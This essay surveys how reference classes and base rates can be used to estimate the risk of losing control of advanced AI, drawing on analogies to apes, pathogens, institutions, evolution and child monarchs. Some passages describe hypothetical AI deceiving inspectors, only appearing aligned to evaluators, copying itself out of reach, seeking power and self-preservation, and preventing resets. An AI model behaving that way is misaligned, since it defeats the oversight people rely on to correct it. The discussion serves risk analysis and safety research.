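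For governments and corporations, the study reports a geometric mean of odds equivalent to 29.4 per cent, against an arithmetic mean of 20.0 per cent. A geometric mean of the probabilities themselves could never exceed their arithmetic mean with the same weights, but a geometric mean of odds can, because it is pulled towards probabilities near 1 as well as those near 0. *Aggregating forecasts*, a LessWrong comment, gives the example of two forecasters who put the chance of rain at 80 and 99 per cent. Their odds of 4 and 99 have a geometric mean of about 20, or 95.2 per cent, while the arithmetic mean of the probabilities is 89.5 per cent.

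For governments and corporations, the extreme figure is the 99.9 per cent of people who are citizens of some state. With equal weights, the seven measures have an arithmetic mean of 46 per cent and a geometric mean of 60 per cent. Without citizenship, these become 37 and 34 per cent, and the arithmetic mean is the higher of the two, as is usual. The study's own weights give 40.1 and 58.8 per cent, and it halves both to allow for AI that moves at a biological pace.

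The geometric mean is also higher than the arithmetic mean for deaths from existing AI systems, but here the reason is that the two averages use different data. Nine of the twelve extrapolations give zero, and Freitas-Groff kept those zeros in the arithmetic mean but replaced them in the geometric mean. Replacing them in both raises the arithmetic mean from 0.072 to 0.159 per cent, above the geometric mean of 0.139 per cent.

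Two other figures look like mistakes. The arithmetic mean for AI's share of the economy, 30.5 per cent, is below the lowest value in its stated range, 34.3 per cent. The overall geometric mean for AI control after fifty years, 25.8 per cent, matters more because it is the upper end of the headline average. It should be between the corresponding figures for the first ten years, 0.8 per cent, and for the eventual share, 3.3 per cent. Combining the four classes' geometric means with equal weights gives about 5 per cent, and giving species extra weight would lower it. The average of 16 per cent is therefore much better supported than the 26 per cent.

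Ville Satopää and colleagues found in 2014 that taking the geometric mean of the odds worked better than averaging probabilities for 1,300 people's forecasts on 69 geopolitical questions. But those forecasters each had some relevant knowledge, whereas reference classes are more like rival theories about what AI resembles. Suppose one class implies a 10 per cent chance of extinction and another implies one in a billion. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 1 in 95,000. Yet anyone who thinks each class is equally likely to be the right one should put the risk at about 5 per cent, the arithmetic mean of the two probabilities.

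On that view, the study's classes point to an extinction risk closer to 4 per cent than to 0.03 per cent. However, each weight is then the probability that its class is the right one, and people who argue about chimpanzees and earlier technologies disagree about those probabilities.

### Other human species

A reader commenting on the study suggested a class it had left out, other human species facing *Homo sapiens*. People facing AI might be more like those species than like mammoths facing humans, because similar species compete for the same resources.

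Freitas-Groff had considered this class and found its base rate too unclear to use. Some people loosely claimed that *Homo sapiens* had wiped out many of the other human species. Freitas-Groff thought climate change had driven most of the extinctions, and found the claims plausible only for Neanderthals and perhaps *Homo floresiensis*, the small people of the Indonesian island of Flores. Counting only Neanderthals gives one species in about 18, or 5.6 per cent, which is close to the study's arithmetic mean for species in general. Freitas-Groff responded by giving the species class more weight.

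The reader asked whether climate was a credible explanation, given that it has become less accepted as the cause of the megafauna extinctions. Freitas-Groff replied that most human species died out much earlier than the megafauna, so the two cases need not have the same cause.

The early dates also make 18 the wrong denominator. For example, *Homo habilis* disappeared more than a million years before *Homo sapiens* existed, so its extinction isn't evidence of what happens when a more capable human species arrives. Only a handful of the others were still alive when *Homo sapiens* spread out of Africa, and none of them survives. If *Homo sapiens* met five species, the rate is 20 per cent if it wiped out one of them and 40 per cent if it wiped out two. Freitas-Groff also excluded species that disappeared by interbreeding with *Homo sapiens*. That is reasonable for a study of extinction, but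 a people may also lose control of its future when newcomers absorb it.

### How much the numbers can support

The many figures come from few independent cases. Of the 17 extinction figures in the species class, 14 are based on extinctions that humans caused, with the figure either left as is or divided by a count of apes or monkeys. Whether to divide depends on whether AI would be more like humans or more like an average ape. Freitas-Groff notes that humans may be the exception because they are the most intelligent species, in which case dividing makes the estimate too low.

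The megafauna record may be better evidence about the effect of speed than about overall risk. In the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly, 62 to 80 per cent of megafauna died out. In Africa and Eurasia, where animals had lived alongside humans or their relatives for much longer, 11 to 26 per cent did.

The classes also measure very different things. A car recall has little in common with human extinction, and Freitas-Groff considers product defects and existing AI systems the least informative classes for that outcome. The measures of AI control are even further from control in the sense of deciding what another party does. The fact that 99.9 per cent of people are citizens of a state doesn't mean that states control 99.9 per cent of resources, and a machine that does half the work in a factory may still do only what the owner wants. When a reader asked about this, Freitas-Groff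 explained that the 5 to 60 per cent describes how much of the future's value will depend on what AI systems do. People could still decide what the systems do. Freitas-Groff's rough guess was that AI would erode human autonomy over about 10 per cent of our future.

Nobody could have observed human extinction, so a record without one is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If each of the 81 inventions had carried a 5 per cent risk of causing extinction, humanity would have had about a 1.6 per cent chance of surviving them all, but any survivors would still have counted 81 inventions and no extinctions. Philosophers disagree about how far this weakens the evidence. The study raises the problem for natural risks such as asteroids, and says that extinction estimates from past inventions depend heavily on the starting distribution.

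Narayanan and Kapoor reject such estimates as a basis for public policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they contrast extinction with car accidents, for which insurers have records from similar drivers. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise finds no precedents or even close analogies for setting the probability.

Freitas-Groff calls the figures rough and encourages readers to adjust them. He presents reference classes as the start of a conversation and concedes that "the playing field for reference class tennis is large". But the study also shows which comparisons someone needs to reach a given number. Only the extinction of the megafauna, without any division, yields a chance of human extinction of 50 per cent or more. Anyone who puts the risk at one in a million has to rely almost entirely on asteroids and similar threats. Freitas-Groff's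 own final estimates were higher than the priors because they also took account of arguments about AI itself.

### Later attempts

*Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*, by the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, is the closest later attempt. Written in late 2023, it counts wars, famines, epidemics and other disasters that killed a large share of humanity within a decade. Such disasters leave survivors to record them, which partly avoids the problem of unobservable extinctions. Events that killed at least 1 per cent of the world's population have happened about twice a century since 1500. For events that killed at least 10 per cent, the rate is about 0.2 per cent a year, or 5 per cent over 25 years.

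Steinhardt found no technology that had directly caused a catastrophe on this scale, so the 10 percentage points he then added for AI were a personal judgement rather than a base rate. He also looked for studies of whether more intelligent species more often drive less intelligent ones to extinction, but found none. The closest study he found reported that more intelligent mammals were less likely to die out themselves during the megafauna extinctions.

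A much newer estimate comes from language models instead of past cases. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gave 241 language models from 33 developers a question from a survey of AI researchers. The median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. The models' answers varied far less than those of human experts, but the models were trained on much of the same human writing, so their answers amount to far fewer than 241 independent estimates. The question covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, so the 10 per cent doesn't contradict Freitas-Groff's lower averages for extinction alone.

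## Features that make a comparison informative

Freitas-Groff weighted each reference class partly by intuition. Statisticians and philosophers have looked for a firmer basis, and most start from the principle that a feature two cases share matters only if it affects the outcome.

Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, put this precisely. Let A be a reference class and B the outcome. A feature C is *statistically relevant* if

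P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A)

A feature is relevant to an outcome if the members of a class with that feature have the outcome more or less often than the class as a whole. If no feature is relevant, the class is *homogeneous*. Reichenbach recommended the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but Salmon recommended the broadest homogeneous one. To estimate the chance that a man will be alive in ten years, Salmon would consider that he is a 42-year-old steeplejack with advanced lung cancer, but not that he has blue eyes. Dividing such steeplejacks by eye colour would not change their survival rate, and each group would have fewer cases from which to estimate it.

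Salmon also requires that we can tell whether a case has a feature without knowing how the case ended. So we can't group draws from an urn by whether the ball was red to estimate how often red comes up, or group agents by whether they overthrew their makers to estimate how often agents do that. This is a formal version of the rule against selecting on the outcome.

A reference class can't show which features affect the outcome if every case in it ended the same way. If Hinton's count of zero is correct and no less capable party has ever controlled a more capable one, the rate of control is zero however we divide the class. We therefore couldn't use the class to learn whether design, speed or any other feature puts people at risk.

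People who trust oversight can make a similar mistake. Salmon retells a joke about a man who stands on a street corner in New York, moaning to keep the wild tigers away. When a passer-by objects that there are no wild tigers around, the man takes this as proof that the moaning works. A company whose AI has never escaped may credit its safeguards, but an AI too weak to escape would have remained contained without them.

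Salmon admits that the rule doesn't always give one answer. Suppose that red comes up in a quarter of the prime-numbered draws and three-quarters of the even-numbered draws, and that neither class can be divided any further. Only the second draw belongs to both classes, because two is the only even prime. Even someone with perfect statistics would then have two equally good estimates for that draw.

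Franklin similarly selects the features that correlate with the outcome, drops any that repeat what another feature already shows, and uses the class of cases that share all the rest. To estimate a house's price, for example, one would use the number of bathrooms but ignore the street number. When there is too little data to measure a correlation, Franklin allows the use of background knowledge, but wants experts or opposing lawyers to challenge it, partly because people give too much weight to rare disasters such as air crashes. Almost every judgement about which features matter for controlling AI has to rest on such background knowledge.

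### Too many conditions or too few

Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, treats the choice of a class as the choice of a statistical model. A very narrow class is like a curve that bends to pass through every point on a graph. It fits the old data perfectly but predicts new data badly, which statisticians call *overfitting*. A very broad class is like a straight line through points that clearly curve. Statisticians have formulas for striking a balance, and one of the best known is the Akaike information criterion:

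AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is how many numbers the model estimates from the data, and L is the probability the fitted model gives to what happened. Lower scores are better, so estimating an extra number helps only if it improves the fit enough to offset the increase in k.

Suppose historians had found 20 attempts to control a more capable agent, 10 of them successful, and that the weaker party had designed the agent in half of the 20. If designers succeeded in seven of their ten attempts and the others in three of ten, using a separate rate for each group lowers the Akaike information criterion (AIC) from 29.7 to 28.4. Lower scores are better, so the cases are worth dividing. If designers had instead succeeded in six and the others in four, dividing the cases would raise the score to 30.9, and it would be better to keep all 20 together. A real difference between 60 and 40 per cent would matter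 a great deal, but 20 cases are too few to show that it exists.

Cheng's formulas can show which side's proposed class is better, which is all a court has to decide. Cheng doesn't claim that they find the best possible class. The sides in the dispute over AI also propose different classes, so Cheng's approach would suit that dispute well if the two sides had a common set of cases to score.

Buchholz (2023), in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*, argues that Cheng's and Franklin's methods work in the case of the drug smuggler Shonubi because the proposed classes used only a few features. When many features matter and there are few cases, we can either include all the features and overfit, or leave some out and use a class we know isn't homogeneous. Controlling AI is a clear example of this dilemma. Buchholz thinks deep neural networks can sometimes escape the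 dilemma, since they can use a huge number of features and still predict new cases well. But they need a great many training examples, which nobody has for agents more capable than their overseers.

### Agreeing with many classes at once

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, reject Buchholz's solution because equally accurate neural networks often disagree about the same person. They propose that we stop choosing a single class. For example, a hospital's model for predicting readmissions should be right on average for old patients, smokers, diabetics and any other group big enough to check.

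Two models could pass all these checks and still disagree about many patients. Roth and Tolbert then form a new class from the patients for whom the first model gives a clearly higher risk than the second, or the other way round. The models' average predictions for that class differ, so at least one of them must be wrong about it, and the patients' records show which. The hospital corrects that model and repeats the process. In one worked example, about 800 rounds and at most 34,000 data points are enough for the two models to agree within five percentage points on 95 per cent of cases.

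Requiring agreement with several classes can occasionally settle even a single case. Roth and Tolbert describe a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only ten of whom paid. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts there paid, as did two of the three Canadians, and Alfred is the only Canadian Boy Scout. These figures show that Alfred paid, although Roth and Tolbert present this as a question the statistics can't answer. If no payer were both a Scout and a Canadian, at least 11 people would have paid. Only ten did, so one payer must be both, and that can only be Alfred. If 20 people had paid, the figures would have left the question open.

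Alfred's case is lucky, and Roth and Tolbert say their method can't generally settle individual predictions. It settles disputes between models that make thousands of predictions, because the cases they disagree on have known outcomes. But people who compare AI to chimpanzees and people who compare it to earlier technologies disagree mainly about agents that don't exist yet. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that the reference class problem isn't really a problem, because we can choose a prediction method that is reliable for the cases we care about. That is good advice for life insurance, but nobody can yet show that any method is reliable for AI that outperforms its overseers.

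### The price of each added feature

At least six features could plausibly affect whether an overseer keeps control: a broad capability gap, design by the overseer, the ability to test and reset the agent, a serious conflict of goals, outside enforcement, and a difference in speed. If each is simply present or absent, there are 2⁶ = 64 kinds of case. If 50 historical cases were spread among them at random, about 29 kinds would have no case. Real cases would leave even more kinds empty, because the features tend to occur together. For example, an overseer who didn't design an agent usually can't reset it.

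Requiring cases to match AI on more features leaves fewer cases to learn from. Six yes-or-no features make 64 kinds of case, so getting ten of each would take at least 640. Even ten would give an imprecise estimate. If five of the ten overseers kept control, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 24 to 76 per cent. Using only two features would leave four kinds, with 12 or 13 cases in each if the 50 cases were split evenly, but each group would then mix cases that differ on the other four features, which may matter.

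How much each feature changes the odds of keeping control probably depends on the other features. Being able to test an agent does little good if nobody will act on the results, and an off switch does little good if nobody notices a problem. Franklin mentions that two features can be relevant together when neither is relevant alone, and hopes that this is rare, but it may be common in questions of control. Assuming that each feature multiplies the odds by a fixed amount would ignore any such interactions, but historians would then need to estimate only seven numbers, the starting odds and six multipliers, which a good collection of cases might support.

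### Similarities with a cause behind them

History has too few cases to fill 64 categories, so people have to use what they know about causes to decide which features to keep. Philosophers have studied this mostly as a question about analogy. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have life because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, suggested in 1966 writing such an argument as a table with a column for each thing compared. Each row shows a similarity between the things, and the connections among a thing's own properties run down its column.

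The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out Hesse's two main conditions for a good argument from analogy. The shared properties must be causally connected to the inferred property, and the two things must not be known to differ in anything essential to that connection. Reid's argument for life on other planets therefore depends on whether having a moon or turning on an axis has anything to do with life.

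Counting similarities isn't enough to judge a comparison, because a closer match can make a weaker argument, as in the encyclopedia's example about Mars. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so perhaps simple organisms could live on Mars. Antarctica is more like Mars today than like Mars 3.5 billion years ago, when the planet was warmer. But cold makes life harder, so the Antarctic microbes are better evidence for life on ancient Mars than on Mars today.

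The same reasoning applies to the comparison with apes. Listing the differences between apes and people doesn't show whether the comparison overstates or understates the danger from AI. Apes could neither design nor test early humans, and if design and testing help an overseer keep control, that difference makes the human position safer than theirs was. But if AI improves much faster than early humans did, that difference makes the human position more dangerous.

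Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia's article, sets two requirements in his own theory. First, the known case must show a clear connection between the shared features and the outcome. Second, there must be some reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, with no *critical* difference to prevent it. A feature is critical if the connection depends on it. In the comparison with surgeons, checks by other surgeons are critical, while surgeons being human matters only if it affects whether those checks work.

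Hesse's causal condition is a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve similarities between lightning and the "electrical fluid" in his laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its ability to melt metal. He knew of no causal link between these properties and the fluid's attraction to pointed metal, but he correctly guessed that points would attract lightning too. He could test his guess, and wrote, "Let the experiment be made." An analogy without a known cause is much riskier when people have to act on it before they can test it.

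Easwaran, reviewing Bartha's *By Parallel Reasoning*, explains that on Bartha's theory an analogy can make a conclusion plausible enough to investigate but can't give it much support. Reid's argument was useful in this way because it led people to ask whether Mars had water and an atmosphere. If life on Earth began in tide pools, it may also matter that the moons of Mars are too small to cause tides. By this standard, the gorilla comparison justifies studying loss of control but gives little reason to think it likely.

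### The four comparisons, feature by feature

The table below applies these ideas to the four main comparisons. "Overseer" means the party that stands for people, and "agent" means the party that stands for AI. In the pathogen comparison, the pathogen is the agent, as it is in Hendrycks's version.

| Feature | Humans and apes | Pathogens and hosts | Institutions and experts | Evolution and humans | People and future AI |
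|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who stands for AI | Humans | Disputed | Experts | Humans | – |
| Capability gap | Broad and large | Host is cleverer, pathogen multiplies faster | Large in one field, small otherwise | Selection has no mind to compare | Disputed |
| Did the overseer design the agent? | No | No | No, but it selects and trains | Shaped it without a plan | Yes, by training |
| Can the overseer inspect, copy, test and reset it? | No | Rabbits no, people partly | Inspect and test only | No | Yes, so far |
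| Conflict of goals | Mostly over land | Sharp, within limits | Usually mild | Partial | Disputed |
| Do third parties enforce rules? | No | Rarely | Yes | No | Yes, so far |
| Speed of change | Humans faster | Pathogen faster | Similar | Humans faster | AI probably much faster |
| Independent cases | About one | Many | Thousands | One | Few or none |
| Selected on the outcome? | Yes | Often | Partly | Yes | – |

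A **capability gap** threatens control when the overseer can't follow what the agent is doing, or when the agent can foresee and block whatever the overseer tries. A surgeon is more capable than a hospital's managers only at surgery, so the managers can still understand an investigator's report about the surgeon and change the locks. Humans are more capable than apes at nearly everything that produces power. How large the gap will be for AI depends partly on who counts as the overseer. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with people who have AI tools of their own, while Hinton and Musk usually compare it with people alone. AI could stay only slightly more capable than people with AI tools even if it became enormously more capable than people without them.

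**Design** matters because it lets an overseer act before the agent can resist. The entry for evolution depends on what we count as design. Natural selection shaped human desires, which is enough for Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison. MacAskill objects to the comparison because natural selection had no aim and never checked the result. The entry for AI also needs a qualification, because developers choose the training but don't directly write the motives it produces.

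**Copying and resetting** let AI developers put a model in the same situation a hundred times, changing one detail to see what it does differently, and the model needn't remember any of the trials. No employer has been able to do this with a person, such as a hospital with a surgeon. But control includes being able to correct and stop an agent, so an overseer who can always reset an agent already has control of it. Anyone who assumes that developers will always be able to reset models, rather than that they can so far, is therefore assuming the conclusion that developers can control them.

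Testing also affects which systems survive. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models people who limit the copying of AI systems they judge to be pursuing their own ends. Strong enough limits favour aligned systems, but a system might instead only look aligned to its evaluators, or copy itself where people can't stop it. For example, if self-directed systems would make 10 per cent more copies than aligned ones, and people halve the copies of those they catch, alignment is an advantage only when people catch more than about 18 per cent of them. A self-directed system that hides well enough to stay below that rate makes more copies than an aligned one. The paper also discusses whether alignment would last once people no longer decided which systems to copy.

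**Goals** matter because an agent that wants what its overseer wants teaches us little about control, which was the problem with the mother and baby example. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues, much as Boudry does, that people select AI for being useful, so nothing in its training should make it want to dominate. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns instead that self-preservation and power-seeking are likely to emerge whatever goal an AI starts with.

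These claims are about different causes, and both could be partly true. A chess program protects its queen because losing it makes winning harder. An AI without any drive to dominate could likewise seek power because power would help it achieve its goal. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* therefore addresses the fear that AI will be like an ambitious ape better than the fear that AI will pursue an ordinary goal too well.

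**Third parties** can supply power that a weak overseer lacks. A patient can't restrain a dishonest surgeon, but the police can. Apes have a few human defenders, but the threats to them also come from humans. Courts and governments can still enforce rules against AI companies, and through them against their systems. That could change if the enforcers come to rely on AI themselves, or if competition weakens them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an overview of research on general-purpose AI, warns that intense competition could make companies less likely to do enough work to prevent a loss of control.

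**Speed** matters because oversight takes time. Someone has to notice a problem, choose a remedy and apply it, and if the agent changes a lot in the meantime, the remedy may fit only an earlier version. Boards and executives think at about the same pace, so we can learn little about large differences in speed from even thousands of cases of corporate oversight. We can learn more from pathogens. Some bacteria can divide every twenty minutes, but doctors still cure most infections because they need only a drug that works on the bacteria present, not a new one for every generation. AI monitors could speed up oversight too, so what matters is the speed of the whole oversight process, including any step that waits for a person.

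The **number of cases** and how they were **selected** affect how much we can learn from a comparison, but not who keeps control. The comparison with institutions seems best on both counts, but it also suffers from survivorship bias. Hospitals and companies that failed badly to control their staff have often closed, so those that remain are partly a selection of successes. The selection effect is harder to avoid in the case of evolution, because only an intelligent species can ask how intelligence arose.

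The conclusion of an analogy can reverse depending on which side represents AI, even when the facts stay the same, as happened with the coronavirus. Hesse's causal condition favours putting AI rather than people in the pathogen's place, because AI has more of the features that make a virus dangerous.

### Which features each side treats as decisive

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) studied where arguments about AI risk diverge. They used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between 2018 and March 2026. On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones, and compared more than 7,000 contradictory pairs. In the average pair, about 40 per cent of the underlying disagreements were about what causes what, 26 per cent were about forecasts, 19 per cent were about present facts,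 and 11 per cent were about values.

Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and found none that were invented, though language models also later sorted the disagreements. The guests aren't a random sample of experts either. Still, the result fits the table, where the disputed entries for AI are about its future abilities and goals. Hardly anybody disputes that developers can copy a model today.

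The optimists most often argued that there is no credible path to superintelligence soon, and that AI lacks the drives of evolved creatures because people design it. In the table's terms, they rely on a small capability gap, on design and on mild conflicts of goals. If developers can give an AI acceptable goals and check that it has them, it matters much less who would win a fight. Optimists who trust institutions also rely on third parties, such as courts and rival systems, which could deal with the few agents that go wrong.

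Pessimists mostly argued that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans, or that technology is moving faster than people can oversee it. They treat the capability gap, the conflict of goals, and speed as the decisive features. They usually know that developers can inspect and reset today's models, but they expect a sufficiently capable AI to deceive its inspectors and prevent the reset, which would change the reassuring entries in the table from "yes" to "no".

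Each side therefore thinks the features it emphasises determine how much the other side's matter. Optimists expect design and testing to prevent a dangerous conflict of goals however capable AI becomes, while pessimists expect a capable enough AI to defeat the testing. Developers will be in a far better position if they learn to recognise bad goals before an AI can hide them. The four comparisons (apes, viruses, boards and evolution) give little evidence about which will happen first, because none involves repeatedly testing an agent while making it more capable.

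Koçak and colleagues also compare two guests in detail. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, expects AI to improve gradually and thinks people's own AI assistants will block hostile ones, as spam filters block junk mail. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He says such control would require the most complex software ever written to run for a century or more without a bug. LeCun replies, in effect, that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough. Yampolskiy answers that people can recover from an ordinary security failure but would get no second chance after an existential one.

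The table omits whether people could recover from a failure. Adding this as a seventh yes-or-no feature would double the number of kinds of case to 128. It would also exclude most of the evidence from institutions, because a hospital can dismiss a bad surgeon and a country can survive a bad general. Nuclear weapons are perhaps the nearest exception. Since 1945, political leaders have relied on officers who understand the weapons far better than they do, and no officer has ever launched one without authority. But the officers' advantage is limited to one field, and other officers watch them.

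## Ways to settle a dispute over reference classes

Optimists and pessimists each favour comparisons that have the features they consider decisive, so one more case rarely changes anyone's mind. They could agree on how to compare reference classes before they agree on an answer. Historians, psychologists and forecasters have tried several ways to do this and have applied some of them to AI.

### Agreeing on what to predict

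People who seem to disagree about AI sometimes have different outcomes in mind. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were worried about it. By the end, the median sceptic put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12 per cent, and the median worried participant put it at 20 per cent. Existential catastrophe was defined strictly, as humanity either dying out or spending at least a million years with fewer than a million people or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

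The groups were much closer on a longer list of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, which included AI halving the population or making people very unhappy. The sceptics' median forecast was 30 per cent and the worried group's was 40 per cent. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how soon things would go wrong and how badly. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, which is closer to the question of control. The worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

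With a lower threshold for harm, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) can even give higher probabilities than AI experts, reversing the usual order. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey on the chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median AI expert put it at 62 per cent and the median superforecaster at 70. Superforecasters made up most of Rosenberg's sceptics, but the people and the question in this survey were different, so it doesn't show that superforecasters have become more worried.

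The same survey shows that people also need to agree on how fast they assume AI will progress. The median expert gave a 2 per cent chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period by 2100 if AI progress is slow until 2030, and a 10 per cent chance if it is rapid. Two people who agree about the chimpanzee comparison could therefore give estimates that differ fivefold because they expect different rates of progress.

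An outcome that is easy to check may not be the one people care about. It is easier to count deaths, for example, than to say when somebody has lost control. Historians have the same difficulty deciding when a monarch lost the throne. In *Delivering Stability*, Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) compared 961 European monarchs who ruled between 1000 and 1800, using two definitions. One, from a reference book by John Morby, doesn't count monarchs murdered by rivals or most of those who died in civil wars. Kokkonen and Sundell's own definition counts both groups but not monarchs removed by foreign enemies.

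| Who inherits | Monarchs | Lost the throne (Morby) | Lost the throne (Kokkonen and Sundell) | Average age at accession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The eldest son | 451 | 8% | 16% | 26 |
| Whoever the elite choose | 386 | 21% | 49% | 30 |
| The ruler's oldest brother | 124 | 43% | 57% | 35 |

The order is the same under both definitions, but the rate for elected monarchs more than doubles. Neither definition covers what happened to Edward III of England, who became king at 14. Roger Mortimer, his mother's lover, ran the country in his name until Edward had him seized and hanged three years later. Edward never lost the throne, so he counts as a success throughout. People could lose control of AI in a similar way, keeping their titles while AI systems make the decisions, and a count of formal takeovers would not include it.

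### Choosing cases before seeing how they ended

Armstrong found his cases by searching for child rulers who had been deposed. Kokkonen and Sundell instead set a rule for which cases to include. They took monarchs of European states, starting in the year 1000 because reliable sources are scarce before then. A critic can apply the same rule and check whether any monarchs are missing.

Even a careful rule for choosing cases can depend on the outcome being studied. Kokkonen and Sundell counted a new succession law only if at least one succession had followed it and the new monarch had kept the throne for a year. This rule sensibly excludes laws that existed only on paper, but it also excludes laws that failed immediately, which makes new laws look safer than they were. As a check, Kokkonen and Sundell also classified states by what they did in practice and got similar results.

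The dispute about AI is harder to settle because everyone already knows how the famous cases ended. Someone who proposes counting "encounters between a species and a much more intelligent one" knows what the result will be. Researchers often guard against this kind of bias by publishing their plan before they collect data, but that does little when the data are well-known history.

As a partial remedy, each side could write its own rule for which cases count, and someone else could collect every case that fits either rule. A second person could then record the features of each case, such as whether the overseer could test the agent, without knowing how it ended. If both rules gave similar rates of lost control, the choice between them would hardly matter. The two sides would also have to agree on the method of analysis, since researchers who analyse the same data often reach different conclusions,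 as Isch, Tetlock and Clark point out in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025).

### Child rulers and adult rulers

Comparing cases within one class can show the effect of a particular feature, even if people disagree about how closely the whole class resembles AI. A reader proposed such a comparison in the comments on Armstrong's post, *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*. A child usually has worse judgement than an adult, so the gap in judgement between ruler and advisers is usually wider when the ruler is a child. If advisers depose child rulers no more often than adult ones, that is some evidence that a wider gap doesn't make betrayal more likely.

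England provides a small version of the test. It had 21 kings from William the Conqueror to Edward VI, and six of them came to the throne at 14 or younger. Three of those six later lost it (Richard II, Henry VI and Edward V), or 50 per cent, compared with three of the other fifteen (Edward II, Edward IV and Richard III), or 20 per cent. If age made no difference, at least three of the boy kings would still lose the throne by chance about one time in five.

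The count also uses the wrong ages. Edward V was 12 when he lost the throne, but Richard II was 32 and Henry VI was 39, so their advisers were no longer dealing with a child. It would be better to count how often kings lost the throne per year of reign, separating the years they reigned as boys from the years they reigned as adults. Boys under 18 reigned for about 44 of the 487 years and lost the throne once, or 2.3 times per hundred years. Adults lost it six times in the remaining years, or 1.4 times per hundred, if we count Henry VI twice because he briefly regained it. The boys' rate would have been zero if Edward V's uncle had not taken the throne from him.

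Kokkonen and Sundell have far more cases, but they too recorded age at accession and did not compare children with adults directly. In one of their models, the risk of losing the throne at any given point in the reign is about 2 per cent higher for each extra year of age at accession. If that held at every age, a man crowned at 40 would run about 1.8 times the risk of a boy crowned at ten. With Morby's definition, the effect is about half as large and could easily be due to chance. Neither result suggests that boys were in more danger, which slightly favours Hanson's view that a less able principal needn't suffer from having able agents.

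This is weak evidence for several reasons. One is that youth gave a king an advantage unrelated to his judgement. Courtiers could expect a young king to reward them for decades, whereas an old king might soon die and be succeeded by someone who favoured others. Human overseers of AI gain no such advantage from being less capable.

Another is that children mostly became rulers where something already protected them. Nobles who could choose their king often wanted a man who could lead an army, so a child was more likely to take the throne where the rule of inheritance was strict. Kokkonen and Sundell adjust for the rule, but they can't fully adjust for how much people respected it. Ward (2022) adds in *Ruling Children* that child kings were fairly common in medieval Europe and that boys had often received some preparation.

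The choice of century matters too. Kokkonen and Sundell cite the criminologist Manuel Eisner, who found that murders of European rulers fell from 1.1 per hundred years of rule in the eleventh century to 0.19 in the eighteenth. According to the University of Cambridge, Eisner suggests that murder became less attractive as laws came to govern how power changed hands. A comparison of medieval children with eighteenth-century adults would therefore partly reflect the change in laws. A single figure for the effect of age can also hide a high risk among small children. Regents like Mortimer don't appear in the data.

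The reader who proposed the test also noted a limit that better data would not remove. The gap in question is

gap = agent's ability − overseer's ability

A child ruler widens the gap in ability between overseer and agent by lowering the overseer's ability, whereas better AI widens it by raising the agent's. An ordinary adviser who could fool a ten-year-old king still had to get past the other nobles, who might want to protect the boy or simply stop a rival. A sufficiently capable AI might get past them too. Cases of child rulers can therefore show whether a weak overseer is in danger when everyone around is of normal ability, but not what happens when the agent is more capable than all of them.

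The succession rule seems to have mattered more than the monarch's age. Kokkonen and Sundell compared periods within the same state and found that the risk of losing the throne was 66 to 79 per cent lower when the eldest son inherited than when the elite chose the king. A likely reason is that an eldest son has less motive to rebel, because he is young enough to wait. But perhaps only kings who were already secure could introduce the rule. If the rule did cause the difference, these monarchs' safety depended more on what their agents stood to gain from betrayal than on how far the agents' abilities exceeded their own.

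### Weighting classes by what they predict

When no single class wins, people can give each one a weight and change the weights as evidence comes in. Suppose that institutions suggest a 5 per cent chance of losing control of advanced AI and that encounters between species suggest 60 per cent. Someone who finds both equally good guides would estimate

0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 60% = 32.5%

Now suppose we observe something that was three times as likely if species are the better guide. By Bayes' rule, the odds between the classes go from 1:1 to 1:3, so the weights become 25 and 75 per cent:

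0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 60% = 46.25%

The figure of three needs to be justified. For example, OpenAI's tests caught a deceptive model, which could support either comparison. The estimate stays at 32.5 per cent if catching it was equally likely under both classes, but falls to 18.75 per cent if catching it was three times as likely under the institutional class.

Neither the fate of gorillas nor the history of auditing implies a particular rate of deception in a company's tests. To predict a rate, people have to add a theory of how their comparison works, and they should write that theory down before the results are in.

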